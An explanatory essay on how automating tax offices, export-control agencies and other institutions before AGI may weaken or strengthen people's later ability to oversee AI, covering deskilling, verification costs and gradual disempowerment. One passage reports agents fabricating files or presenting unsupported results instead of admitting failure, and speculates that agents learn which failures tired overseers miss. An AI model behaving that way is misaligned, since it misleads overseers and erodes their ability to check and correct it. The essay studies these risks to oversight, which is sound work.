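# How automating institutions before AGI affects people's ability to oversee later AI

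## What it takes to oversee an AI system, and what is being automated

Government agencies, audit firms, stock exchanges and research organisations are handing work to AI systems before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. These institutions, or others like them, will have to watch, question and sometimes stop the more capable systems that follow. People disagree about whether automating now will help or hinder that oversight.

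Automating work in a tax office could weaken or strengthen its staff's ability to oversee later AI. Suppose a model takes over choosing which returns to audit. After ten years, the office may have examiners who never learned to choose returns themselves and cannot tell when the model is wrong. Or it may have staff with ten years' practice at catching a model's mistakes, who would be the obvious people to oversee its successor. Many tax administrations already use AI. In 2016, 9% did, according to *Tax administration then and now* (2025), a review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). By 2023 the share had reached 69%, according to the summary in VATupdate's *OECD report Tax Administration 2025* (2025).

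### What oversight requires

Overseeing an AI system means watching it, judging what it does, and being able to correct or stop it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight is deliberate, so an organisation has to assign people to it and train them. They measure its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a clerk who sits beside a system but never improves an outcome is not providing effective oversight.

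*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for the individual overseer. The person needs causal power, a real ability to change the system or its effects, which a broken stop button does not give. They need epistemic access, which means knowing enough to see a risk and what would reduce it. They need self-control, which is hard to maintain in a job dull enough to make any normal person's mind wander. And they need fitting intentions, meaning they want to reduce the risk.

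Those conditions describe one person at one moment, but an institution has to meet them year after year while its staff and systems change. To do that, it needs oversight capacity, which has six parts. The examples come from tax offices. Several are from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), as described in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

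- Skill: a revenue agent who has been through many firms' books can tell when a model has flagged an honest return.
- Information: the office knows which AI systems it runs. (The IRS began work on one to spot possible insider threats in November 2022, and listed it in its AI inventory only in June 2025.)
- Tools: a dashboard shows security staff how risky each user's activity in a store of taxpayer data looks.
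- Time: an official can open the return behind a risk score before the next score arrives.
- Authority to intervene: the official who reads the score can decline to start the audit.
- Institutional memory: staff or files can still explain why the office bought a system and what the contract allows.

A shortage of one part of oversight can make the others useless, though an institution can sometimes substitute one for another. Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop had become "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Rojas would let AI agents do the work and report back, but with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of the networks they run on. This replaces staff time with tools and tight limits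 on what the agents may access. An adviser from US Customs and Border Protection at the same conference wanted to keep people in the loop.

Different people in an institution also hold different parts of its capacity for oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of how a system behaves over many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. In a tax office, the official who reads one risk score provides real-time oversight, while a data scientist who monitors the model for drift over thousands of returns provides systemic oversight. An office can lose the data scientist while keeping the official. Something like this happened at the IRS, where the team that governs AI use told GAO it had lost more than three-quarters of its staff, including contractors, in 2025. Officials still reviewed individual scores, but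 far fewer people were left to keep track of the systems that produced them.

### How skill and memory go missing

People can lack the skill to check a machine because they have lost it or because they never learned it. Skill erosion, which researchers also call deskilling, is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. A tax examiner who chose audits for fifteen years and then followed a model's ranking for five may become slower and less sure when choosing unaided. Failure to acquire skill affects newcomers. A recruit who joins after the model is introduced never learns the job by sorting returns, because the model does that work. A refresher course may revive the examiner's old skill, but it is a poor substitute for the years of routine cases the recruit missed.

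Even people who still have the skill to check a machine's output can make mistakes through automation bias, the tendency to accept that output over other evidence, including their own judgement. Sterz and colleagues cite an older description of people using the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The examiner could have seen that the flagged return was honest, but did not look. People can also make the opposite mistake of overriding correct outputs because they trust the system too little or themselves too much. Gaube and colleagues list automation bias, reduced practice and missing feedback as causes of lost expertise. They see a dilemma, because relying on AI may weaken the expertise needed to oversee it.

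Institutional memory is what an organisation, rather than any one person, knows through its staff, records and routines. Some of what the staff know is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and never fully write down. The IRS is building AI tools that read its old computer code, describe how it works and draft a modern replacement. One of them covers the Business Master File, which runs on a programming language about sixty years old, and the agency expects to need fewer staff who know such languages. An accurate translation will let many more people read the code. But if the translation omits an exception that a programmer added decades ago for a good reason, the person who would have noticed may have retired.

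The IRS has also lost institutional memory more directly, through workforce cuts rather than automation. About 30% of its workforce, or 31,273 employees, left or agreed to leave between January 2025 and January 2026, according to *Snapshot Report* (2026) from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). Almost 40% of those who left had more than eleven years' experience, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Took Big Hits as Experienced Workers Accepted DOGE Deals* (2026). The agency lost 40% of employees aged 55 or over and 43% of those under 25, so many of the people who might have learned from experienced staff left too. The IRS invited 1,262 former employees to return, but only 422 had done so by January 2026. GAO found that when the IRS had to justify individual contracts, its research staff struggled to answer some of the questions because the procurement colleagues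 who knew the technical details had left. These losses give an idea of how hard institutional memory is to recover, though they aren't evidence about the effects of automation.

### Doing a task, checking it, and taking it back

The question "Can people still do the job?" could refer to any of three abilities: doing a task, checking a machine that does it, or taking the task back when the machine fails. Automation can improve one and damage another.

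The gains from automation are easiest to see in the work itself. Some tax authorities have cut the time they spend tracking non-compliance with value-added tax from nine months to three, according to an OECD official in Bloomberg Government's *AI Slashes VAT Non-Compliance Tracking Time, OECD Official Says* (2026). Whether the six months saved help anyone oversee the system depends on whether the authority has its analysts test the model or lets them go.

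Checking an AI system's work is a different job from doing the work, and experts in the original task do not necessarily adapt to it easily. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about fifteen seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and look there, or to concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops were not designed to measure how many errors each approach catches. But checking everything amounts to doing the task again, so people who want to check selectively need to know where the AI tends to go wrong.

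Decisions can be divided between an AI system and a person according to how uncertain the system's output is. In a design that Sterz and colleagues describe, the system proposes a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen minimum probability. If the set has only one answer, the decision goes through without a person. Otherwise, a person picks from the set, and on certain tasks this has produced more accurate decisions. If a tax office ran its reviews this way, its examiners would spend their time on hard cases and see few easy ones. This would help accuracy now, but it is less clear that it would help train recruits.

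Taking a task back from an AI system is the most demanding kind of oversight for an institution. Gaube and colleagues use "handover" for the individual case, in which a person takes control because the AI has failed or reached the limit of its competence. That person must already understand the situation. An office also needs enough trained people, working procedures and usable records. Doing the work and checking the AI depend on each other here too. IRS officials told GAO that fewer enforcement staff will mean fewer audits, and so less of the data on audit results that the agency needs to train and update its models. An office that stops doing the work by hand may lose both its fallback and some of the evidence it would have used to detect that the model was getting worse.

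### Which system, and compared with what

An institution that oversees its current AI system well may be badly prepared for the next one. An examiner may learn that a particular risk model flags too many restaurants, but that knowledge stops being useful when the model is replaced. The legal power to switch a system off, a habit of testing before purchase, and records of past failures stay useful for longer. Sterz and colleagues point to an irony that grows as systems improve: developers build many AI systems to outperform human experts, and those same experts then end up supervising them. Gaube and colleagues note that real-time oversight may not be feasible where many AI agents interact, and that institutions may need to build in limits before deployment. Overseeing a later system could therefore require a different mix of the six parts, with less reading of individual cases and more verification,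 which means establishing whether a system behaves as its makers claim. Results from today's tools apply to later oversight only to the extent that it requires the same abilities.

"Better or worse placed" also needs a comparison, and there are three plausible ones.

The simplest case is no automation, where the office keeps choosing audits by hand. Overseers there would be stretched too. The OECD review found that 60% of tax administrations report falling staff numbers, and that the population per full-time employee rose by around 15% between 2014 and 2023.

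The office could also automate more slowly, adopting the same systems over more years, training its examiners alongside them and continuing to audit a sample of returns by hand. Pace can matter even when the end point is the same. Heckman (2026) reported in *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities* that IRS headcount after the cuts is in line with historical levels, but that the cuts came fast and many experienced employees left. An agency that reached the same size over a decade would have had time to pass on more of its knowledge.

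The remaining comparison is with late, rushed automation. The office puts off automating for years, then a budget crisis or a backlog pushes it to adopt very capable systems within months, before anyone on its staff has supervised even a simple one.

The significance of a finding depends on which of these alternatives it is compared with. Suppose five years of using a risk model leave examiners worse at choosing audits unaided. Compared with no automation, that is a loss. Compared with slower automation, it is a loss only if going slowly would have avoided it. Compared with a late rush, it might be worth accepting, provided the office used the five years to learn how to test models and write contracts that let it shut them down. A trial that gives some workers an AI tool and others none addresses only the comparison with no automation. The other comparisons require argument, or evidence from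 institutions that automated at different speeds.

### How far automation has gone by late 2026

Automation is uneven across the four kinds of institution. US federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Cohn reported in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (2026) that by September 2026 the IRS alone had hundreds, some of which it had not yet assessed for risk. Audit firms are at an earlier stage. The Irish Times reported in *AI asked 'better questions' than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026) that KPMG, one of the four largest firms, had carried out its first AI-based audit of a UK-listed company, a member of the FTSE 250 index. KPMG said the AI asked better questions than its accountants on some points, but people still had to step in. Automation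 is much older in financial markets, where exchanges' computers match orders and trading firms' programs place many of them without a person approving each trade. In research, an official at the US National Institutes of Health said that AI lets the institute find out in days, instead of the months it once took, that an idea has failed, according to Will.

There are three main views of where this leads. The first is that automation weakens people's ability to oversee AI, because they stop practising the work they need to understand to check a machine. The second is that automation strengthens this ability by giving overseers more time, better tools and early experience of how AI fails. The third is that institutions will adapt as they have to earlier technologies, changing their rules, training and controls as problems emerge.

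## The case that automation wears down the ability to oversee

The argument that automation weakens oversight doesn't need malicious AI or foolish managers. It rests on four claims about skill and cost:

1. People keep a skill by practising it.
2. Automation takes away the practice.
3. Checking a machine's work requires the same skill as doing the work.
4. Competition stops organisations from giving the work back to people.

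If all four are true, people will be least able to oversee AI systems when those systems are most capable and their mistakes could do the most harm.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic statement of the argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers who see human operators as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks they can't automate, and also has to watch the computer and take over when it fails.

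Taking over from an automated system is hard for someone who rarely does it. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. Skills erode without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer run the plant may control it like a novice. The operator also takes over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to respond quickly to an alarm has no time for this.

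Newer operators may never have had the skill. Bainbridge argued that people learn how a process behaves only by using their knowledge and seeing whether it works, and that they understand and remember little from classroom teaching alone. Former manual operators monitored the first automated plants, "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. An institution could therefore automate and see no harm for many years, because the people checking the machine learned the job before it arrived.

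Even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a computer display where almost nothing happens. The plant can use an alarm instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that if the plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task".

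Reliability makes these problems worse. Operators who rarely have to step in get little practice, so the most successful automated systems may require the greatest investment in training. Tax examiners will stay in practice at spotting errors if their risk model wrongly flags every tenth return, but not if it is wrong once in ten thousand returns, even though that one error may matter a great deal.

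Bainbridge drew on studies of plant operators and of attention, but argued mostly from how process plants work. Some of the argument applies poorly to offices, because a tax examiner doesn't need a feel for timing and usually has days to respond, while a reactor operator may have seconds. The claim that people build up knowledge only by using it applies much better, and the economic version of the argument depends on that claim.

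### Cheap work and expensive checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the argument from one operator to a whole economy. They imagine every task lined up from 0 to 1, with the easiest to automate first. The cost of automating task $i$ is

$$c_A(i) = \frac{i}{K_C}$$

where $K_C$ is the scale of automation, which combines computing power with reusable knowledge. Doubling $K_C$ halves the cost of automating every task. A machine takes over a task when $c_A(i)$ falls below $w$, the human wage.

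Someone also has to verify the result, which costs

$$c_H(i) = w \cdot \frac{t_{fb}(i)}{S_{nm}}$$

Here $t_{fb}(i)$ is the time it takes to find out whether the work was right, which ranges from milliseconds for an error that stops a program from compiling to years for an investment in a start-up. $S_{nm}$ is the stock of human experience, which lets an expert foresee a result instead of waiting for it. People can afford to verify a task if $c_H(i)$ is below $B$, the most anyone will pay to have it checked.

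Let $m_A$ be the share of tasks that machines can do for less than the human wage, and $m_H$ the share that people can afford to verify. The measurability gap is the difference between them:

$$\Delta m = m_A - m_H$$

More computing power ($K_C$) pushes $m_A$ towards 1 but doesn't change $m_H$, because $K_C$ doesn't appear in the equation for verification. People can afford to verify more tasks only if wages fall, budgets rise, results come in sooner or they gain more experience, which takes years.

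### Why the gap widens

Experience can also shrink. Catalini and colleagues describe its rate of change as

$$\dot{S}_{nm} = T_m + T_{sim} - d\,S_{nm}$$

where $T_m$ is the time people spend on measurable work, the kind that machines can take over, $T_{sim}$ is the time they spend on deliberate practice, and $d$ is the rate at which experience fades. Automating routine work reduces $T_m$. Unless people practise more to make up for it, experience falls until it settles at $(T_m + T_{sim})/d$. The authors call this the Missing Junior Loop, because routine work is how junior staff used to become the experts who could check it.

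To see how the gap can grow, suppose a tax office has a wage $w$ and a verification budget $B$ that both equal 1. Errors take longer to appear in harder tasks, with $t_{fb}(i) = 10i$, and staff lose a tenth of their experience each year. They do no deliberate practice but do all the routine work the machines leave, so $T_m = 1 - m_A$.

At first $K_C$ is 0.4, so machines can cheaply do 40% of tasks. Staff spend 60% of their time on routine work, which keeps their experience at 0.6/0.1 = 6. With that much experience they can afford to verify 60% of tasks, including everything the machines do. Then $K_C$ doubles to 0.8 and stays there.

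| | Before | Just after doubling | Ten years later | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience, $S_{nm}$ | 6 | 6 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Tasks cheap to automate, $m_A$ | 40% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks affordable to verify, $m_H$ | 60% | 60% | 35% | 20% |
| Measurability gap, $\Delta m$ (percentage points) | −20 | 20 | 45 | 60 |

Better machines immediately raise the gap by 40 points. Lost experience then raises it by another 40, although the machines have stopped improving. Eventually, 60% of the office's tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Because the equation counts an hour of practice as equal to an hour of work, staff would have to spend 40% of their time practising to keep their experience at 6, which is all the time the new machines freed. Different numbers would give a different gap, but experience would still keep falling for years after the machines arrived.

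Experts who already have the skill face another problem, which Catalini and colleagues call the Codifier's Curse. When an examiner corrects a risk model, developers can use the record of that correction to train a more capable successor. An expert who refuses to leave such records achieves little, because a competitor will accept the fee and supply them. Catalini and colleagues discuss this effect but do not include it in their core equations. They also say that audited records and registries of past incidents make errors quicker to find. The examiner's corrections could therefore also make verification quicker, if the office keeps them and uses them to test the next model.

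A firm may know that it cannot verify an AI system's work and still profit from using it. Suppose a check costs 2 and would prevent an expected loss of 5, but the firm would bear only a tenth of that loss. The firm would spend 2 to save itself 0.5, so it skips the check, although everyone together would have been better off by 3. Catalini and colleagues give the example of software that passes all its tests but contains a hidden vulnerability. They call the resulting harm a "Trojan Horse" externality, an externality being a cost that falls on people outside the decision, and write it as

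$$X_A = (1-\tau)(1-s_v)L_a$$

$L_a$ is the amount of AI labour in use, $s_v$ is the share of it that people can verify, and $\tau$ is alignment, here meaning how closely the work matches what people intended. In the model, alignment decays faster as the measurability gap widens, and people can restore it only by spending time on steering and checking. The harm can therefore grow because firms use more AI, people verify less of its work, or the unverified work matches people's intentions less closely.

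Competition makes this hard to reverse. A firm that checks everything, or that gives junior work back to people to train them, has costs its rivals avoid. In an article from the MIT Sloan business school, Catalini argued that calls to restrict AI to augmenting human work are unlikely to succeed under this pressure.

### Tired overseers and training data

Overseers can also become less effective within a single working day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue among people who use AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps by themselves. Users have to approve the agent's actions while trying to get a job done, and after enough requests, many stop paying close attention to what they approve.

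Careless approvals could affect later systems too. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and often judge agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove. A tired person's approval looks the same in that data as a careful person's. If training rewards approval, the system may learn to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. These make the next user less careful, and that user's approvals go into the next round of training. Agents might also learn which failures people tend to miss. Mitchell and colleagues cite tests in which agents that could not finish a task fabricated files or presented unsupported results instead of reporting the failure.

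They describe this as a potential loop. There is some evidence for parts of it, but nobody has measured the whole loop. Mitchell and colleagues cite *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studied real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found some in which users' beliefs, values or actions became less in line with reality. Users rated those conversations favourably. So favourable ratings can reward behaviour that leaves people worse informed, but it doesn't follow that training on the ratings has made later models harder to oversee. The loop would also depend on developers treating approvals as proof of good work without checking them against anything else.

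Mitchell and colleagues sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". This covers both fatigue and the loss of skill over years, and a break relieves only the fatigue. To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan is under way. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to get used to them. This is a good reason to doubt that adaptation will be easy, although it doesn't show how much ability people lose in the meantime.

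### When institutions stop needing people

Automation may also remove one of the reasons institutions serve people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people keep economies and governments in line with their interests in two ways. They do so explicitly, through actions such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions depend on people's work and cooperation and so cannot neglect them too badly. The paper argues that the implicit influence may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

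Governments depend on people for taxes, administration and security. Officials use discretion when they apply the law, and soldiers and police officers can refuse orders. If a minister wanted a tax office to audit the government's critics, human examiners might refuse, work slowly or tell a journalist, whereas a model configured to select those critics would produce the list. The law may forbid such audits, but it probably doesn't require the office to employ people who might object to them. Replacing the examiners therefore removes an unwritten safeguard, even if the model is better at finding unpaid tax.

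Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. Citizens who pay little tax tend to engage less in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the army and social elites loyal. A state that drew its revenue from AI companies and used AI for policing and administration would depend on its citizens even less.

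The authors expect competition to push institutions to rely more on AI. Companies that keep strict human oversight would lose ground to those that hand more decisions to AI, and countries would fear falling behind their rivals. Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which the authors call anticipatory disinvestment. The supply of future experts could therefore begin to shrink before their work is automated.

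People's ability to oversee AI could start to wear down while they are still nominally in charge. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents acting alone. If those teams are more productive, they could displace people who work without AI, even if the teams' work reflects human values less well.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another could reduce people's influence. If a government taxed AI profits and shared them out, for instance, citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them for taxes, giving them less influence over the government. They conclude that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the systems it lives in, and might even die out. They support this with reasoning and historical comparison, and call for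 ways to measure how much influence people are losing.

### Does checking always need the skill of doing?

The claim that people must be able to do a task in order to check it is the most clearly false as a general rule. Catalini and colleagues themselves note that people can confirm that a mathematical proof is correct, or that an AI system has predicted a protein's shape correctly, without understanding how the system found the answer. In such cases of "easy verification", people can safely use an AI's work even when it far outperforms them at the task.

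Most institutions do some tasks that are easy to verify and others that are hard. When a risk model flags a tax return and the audit finds unpaid tax, anyone can see that the model was right. Returns that it wrongly passes over are harder to find, because nobody audits them. The tax office could audit a random sample, but it would need people who can examine a return without the model's help. A few such people may be enough to check a great deal of automation in work like this, but the office cannot do without them.

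Bainbridge described a paradox in which automation gives the operator a task that only someone controlling the process directly can do, but also discussed ways to ease it, such as practice on simulators and displays that show what the process should be doing. Some processes don't require anyone to take over. If a plant is simple and cheap to shut down, an automatic system can do it. A tax office could suspend a faulty risk model for a week with little harm, but an agency that pays people's benefits cannot stop paying them while it looks for an error. The argument therefore applies most strongly where errors are slow to appear, the work has to continue, and no independent test exists.

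Competition also affects some institutions more than others. Audit firms and trading firms can lose business to faster rivals, but a tax office has no competitors. A tax office may still automate to save money, and lost staff are expensive to replace, but a legislature can decide to fund more staff. Catalini and colleagues also expect firms to keep hiring expert checkers where failures are costly to the firm itself, as in healthcare, finance and defence.

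The remaining two claims are that skill fades without practice and that automation takes the practice away. Both can be tested with experiments and workplace records, though results from one profession may not hold in another.

### Are the model's costs realistic?

The measurability gap widens in the model partly because of how Catalini and colleagues define the cost of verification. They multiply the expert's wage by the full time an error takes to appear, even if the check takes only an afternoon, because the expert remains responsible for the outcome throughout. That makes sense for an investor who has put money into a company for ten years, but less sense for a tax examiner, who doesn't become more expensive because an appeal takes three years. If the cost depended mainly on the hours spent checking, many slow tasks would become affordable to verify.

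Slow feedback also affects work done by people. Nobody knows for years whether a human investor chose well, or whether an examiner was right to leave a tax return alone. The model includes a cost for verifying machines' work but not people's, so it isn't enough to show that automation leaves more errors undiscovered. A machine could still be worse, because it may repeat one error across thousands of cases, but that claim needs separate evidence.

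How lost experience affects the cost of verification depends on wages. In the core model, wages are fixed, so losing experience makes verification more expensive. In an extension, Catalini and colleagues consider wages that rise faster than experience, which makes the most experienced experts the most expensive to use. A less experienced workforce would then be cheaper to use for checking, the opposite of the core result. They use this case to explain why firms may be unable to afford the best experts, but note that wages could also rise as experts become scarce, which would restore the original effect. The paper doesn't estimate its equations from data, so which effect is stronger remains an empirical question. It also takes the growth of computing power and the size of verification budgets as given.

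The most important assumption Catalini and colleagues make is that computing power makes work cheaper but doesn't provide trustworthy verification. They agree that using AI to verify AI would be cheap, but they assume that a checker built like the system it checks will share its blind spots, so that alignment decays much faster. They represent this with a penalty, $\kappa_{corr}$, which they take to be much larger than 1 without measuring it. Tests of AI checkers can show whether the penalty is that large. If it is small, the measurability gap could stay narrow even as human experience declines.

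### Objections to gradual disempowerment

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a self-described set of rough notes, gives the fullest objections to Kulveit and colleagues. It accepts that people may lose their wages, but points out that some will still own capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, and if they do, governments can tax them. The essay concludes that the likely result is extreme concentration of power among a few people, rather than the disempowerment of everyone.

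This objection weakens the prediction that humanity as a whole will lose control, but it gives much less reason to think that oversight will survive. If a few owners and officials control the automated tax office, everyone else has still lost the protection that human examiners gave them. The essay agrees that states may stop putting citizens' interests first once they no longer need citizens' labour.

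The essay also argues that it is unlikely that everyone, including the most powerful, would lose control unless AI systems are misaligned. Otherwise, the leaders of a few powerful countries and companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and could probably coordinate because there are so few of them. Its guess is that universal disempowerment with alignment solved is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Kulveit and colleagues hold that societies can drift away from human interests even if every AI system follows its instructions. Part of this disagreement is over what "aligned" means. A system that faithfully maximises a company's profits is aligned with the company, but it may do nothing for people the company no longer needs. The essay concedes that society might solve the technical problem and still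 choose not to build AI that is truthful and represents people's interests. It adds that if AI did represent those interests well, handing decisions to it could be a great improvement on flawed human judgement.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and leave out conflict and people's ability to resist. People act on what they expect to happen, as when depositors cause a bank to fail because they believe it will. Widespread fear of disempowerment could likewise produce political movements that slow or redirect automation. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice the problem and coordinate, but answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect a struggle, but not to expect that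 people would win. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the operators kept in practice by switching the process to manual whenever managers were away at night, but they could do this only until managers began to stay for the night shift.

The essay's last major objection is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, possibly with help from powerful AI. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* lists leaving the problem to future aligned AI among the ways researchers avoid engaging with it. That may be true of some researchers, but it doesn't refute the objection. A better answer comes from Bainbridge, who noted that an automatic control system can hide a fault by compensating for it, so that operators see no trend until the fault is beyond control. An institution in that position could have years to respond but no longer have anyone who could tell that it needed to.

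## The case that automation gives overseers more capacity

People who think automation can strengthen oversight argue that regulated firms are adopting AI too, so an agency that keeps working by hand has to follow more and faster activity with the same staff. Its examiners may keep their skills but still be able to inspect only a small part of what the agency is responsible for.

### The adoption gap

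Lizka Vaintrob's 2025 essay for the research organisation Forethought, *The AI Adoption Gap*, argues that the US federal government uses AI less than the private sector does and will probably fall further behind. Vaintrob defines adoption broadly, from giving employees an AI assistant to automating whole procedures. Her evidence in April 2025 was indirect. Private-sector job listings were four times as likely to involve AI as public-sector ones, and public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. The Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, leaving little for civilian regulators.

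Many of the causes are older than AI. Agencies have few technical staff, slow purchasing rules and outdated computer systems, and officials who try something new risk much blame for a modest reward. Competition pushes companies to adopt AI, and those that use it well gain money and experience that help them adopt the next system sooner.

Vaintrob adds that even a constant delay can produce a growing gap. Suppose the best AI systems' capability score doubles every year, and an agency always uses systems that are two years old. When firms' systems score 4, the agency's score 1, and the gap is 3. Two years later the scores are 16 and 4, and the gap is 12. But the firms' systems are still four times as capable as the agency's, so the agency is keeping up if it can inspect a system with a tool a quarter as capable, and falling behind if its tools have to stay within a fixed number of points of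 the systems they inspect. The agency does worse on either measure if the delay grows, as Vaintrob expects when firms build on their early gains.

She thinks the gap might not widen if AI progress stalls, adoption becomes a national priority, or the government takes more direct control of AI development. Otherwise, AI companies and their systems could start doing increasingly consequential things that regulators don't understand or supervise. Power could also shift within the government, because an office that uses AI well can handle more work and may gradually take over other offices' responsibilities.

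### What automated export controls would add

One of Vaintrob's examples is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports of sensitive technology. The US government uses export controls to limit who can train advanced AI models, so BIS is already involved in overseeing AI. Vaintrob suggests BIS could use AI to forecast supply chain disruptions and to monitor compliance automatically.

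BIS had no such system when the Chinese company Huawei arranged to obtain millions of logic dies, the processing parts of chips, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through another company, Sophgo. BIS learned of this only after a private firm that takes chips apart to study them found the evidence and alerted TSMC, which notified BIS. Senator Jim Banks describes the case in a letter to the bureau, which his office published as *Senator Banks Urges BIS to Modernize Technology to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (2026). He wants BIS to consider buying this kind of teardown data, along with software that maps relationships between companies and flags suspicious purchases.

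An AI system that combined reports on dismantled chips with trade records and company registers would mainly improve BIS's information and tools. An analyst could see that an unknown buyer shares a director with a banned company, or has ordered far more chips than its business seems to need. The system would also save analysts time they now spend on paperwork.

The system's effect on analysts' skill would depend on how they used that time. Analysts who investigated the flagged companies would learn which warnings deserve attention, while those who only confirmed the system's ranking would lose practice, like the plant operators Bainbridge described. The bureau could build institutional memory if it kept its own record of each warning and what came of it, instead of leaving those records with a supplier.

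The system would not give BIS more authority or make its leaders more willing to use the authority they have. In a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, wrote that BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. It processed 30,500 applications, 20% fewer than its annual average for 2019–2023. By July 2026 it had gone more than nine months without adding a company to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Warren cited press reports that BIS had declined to add over 100 companies flagged as security risks, and that the under secretary in charge was holding up applications to review them himself. Warren belongs to the opposition party and was asking BIS for an explanation, but Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* also attributes the delays to tighter reviews and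 to staff turnover of nearly 20%. Software could speed up the paperwork, but if officials had already decided not to act on 100 warnings, it would mostly produce more warnings that they don't act on.

The bureau's job is growing. In November 2026 it issued a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that restricts chip exports to overseas data centres if they rent out large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Exporters and data centres have to check who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. BIS now has to find out who is using a chip remotely as well as where the chip is, which would be hard to do by hand for large numbers of chips.

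### Why waiting could be worse

An agency can't acquire this capacity in a few months, because it has to buy the tools, train its staff, hire and vet new people, and update sensitive systems. In 2022, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, recommended AI and new software for export controls and reported that BIS had been chronically underfunded, according to Nextgov's *US Export Controls 'in Urgent Need' of a Tech Upgrade, Experts Say* (2022). In 2026, Banks still called the bureau's core technology antiquated.

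Vaintrob's main worry about delay is that it may end in late, rushed automation, set off by a conspicuous failure or an administration's sudden interest in AI. An agency automating in a rush would have less time to test systems, secure them or develop its own. It might also have fewer companies to buy from, and so less power to demand good terms. The systems available by then would be more capable and probably more independent, which would make a badly tested one more dangerous.

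A tax office that starts with a model for ranking returns can learn from mistakes that usually just waste an audit. An office that starts ten years later might have to learn with a system that opens audits, writes to taxpayers and settles disputes, bought from the only supplier able to deliver it in time.

This is a plausible argument for starting early, but Vaintrob doesn't compare agencies that automated early with agencies that automated late. Waiting also has some advantages, since later systems may be more reliable and late adopters can copy safeguards that worked elsewhere. The argument also depends on agencies using the extra years to build expertise, test systems and improve safeguards, and the US government's recent record gives some reason to doubt that they will.

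### How US agencies have used the time

Federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, up from 710 in 2023, according to Brookings. The total rose by 69% from 2024 to 2025, although some of the growth probably came from clearer instructions about what to report. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives a similar total but describes it as more than double the previous year's. It also counts 56 agencies, while Brookings counted 41. At 11 agencies covered by GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), reported uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while all uses of AI rose from 571 to 1,110.

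Civilian agencies are therefore adopting AI quickly, but these numbers aren't enough to tell whether they are catching up with companies. A statistical program and a system that helps decide benefit claims can each count as one use. Of the uses whose stage is known, nearly 60% were still at the pilot stage or earlier. Adoption also varies widely with agency size, with large agencies reporting an average of 211 uses each in 2025 and small ones an average of five. The Defense Department and some intelligence agencies don't have to report their uses.

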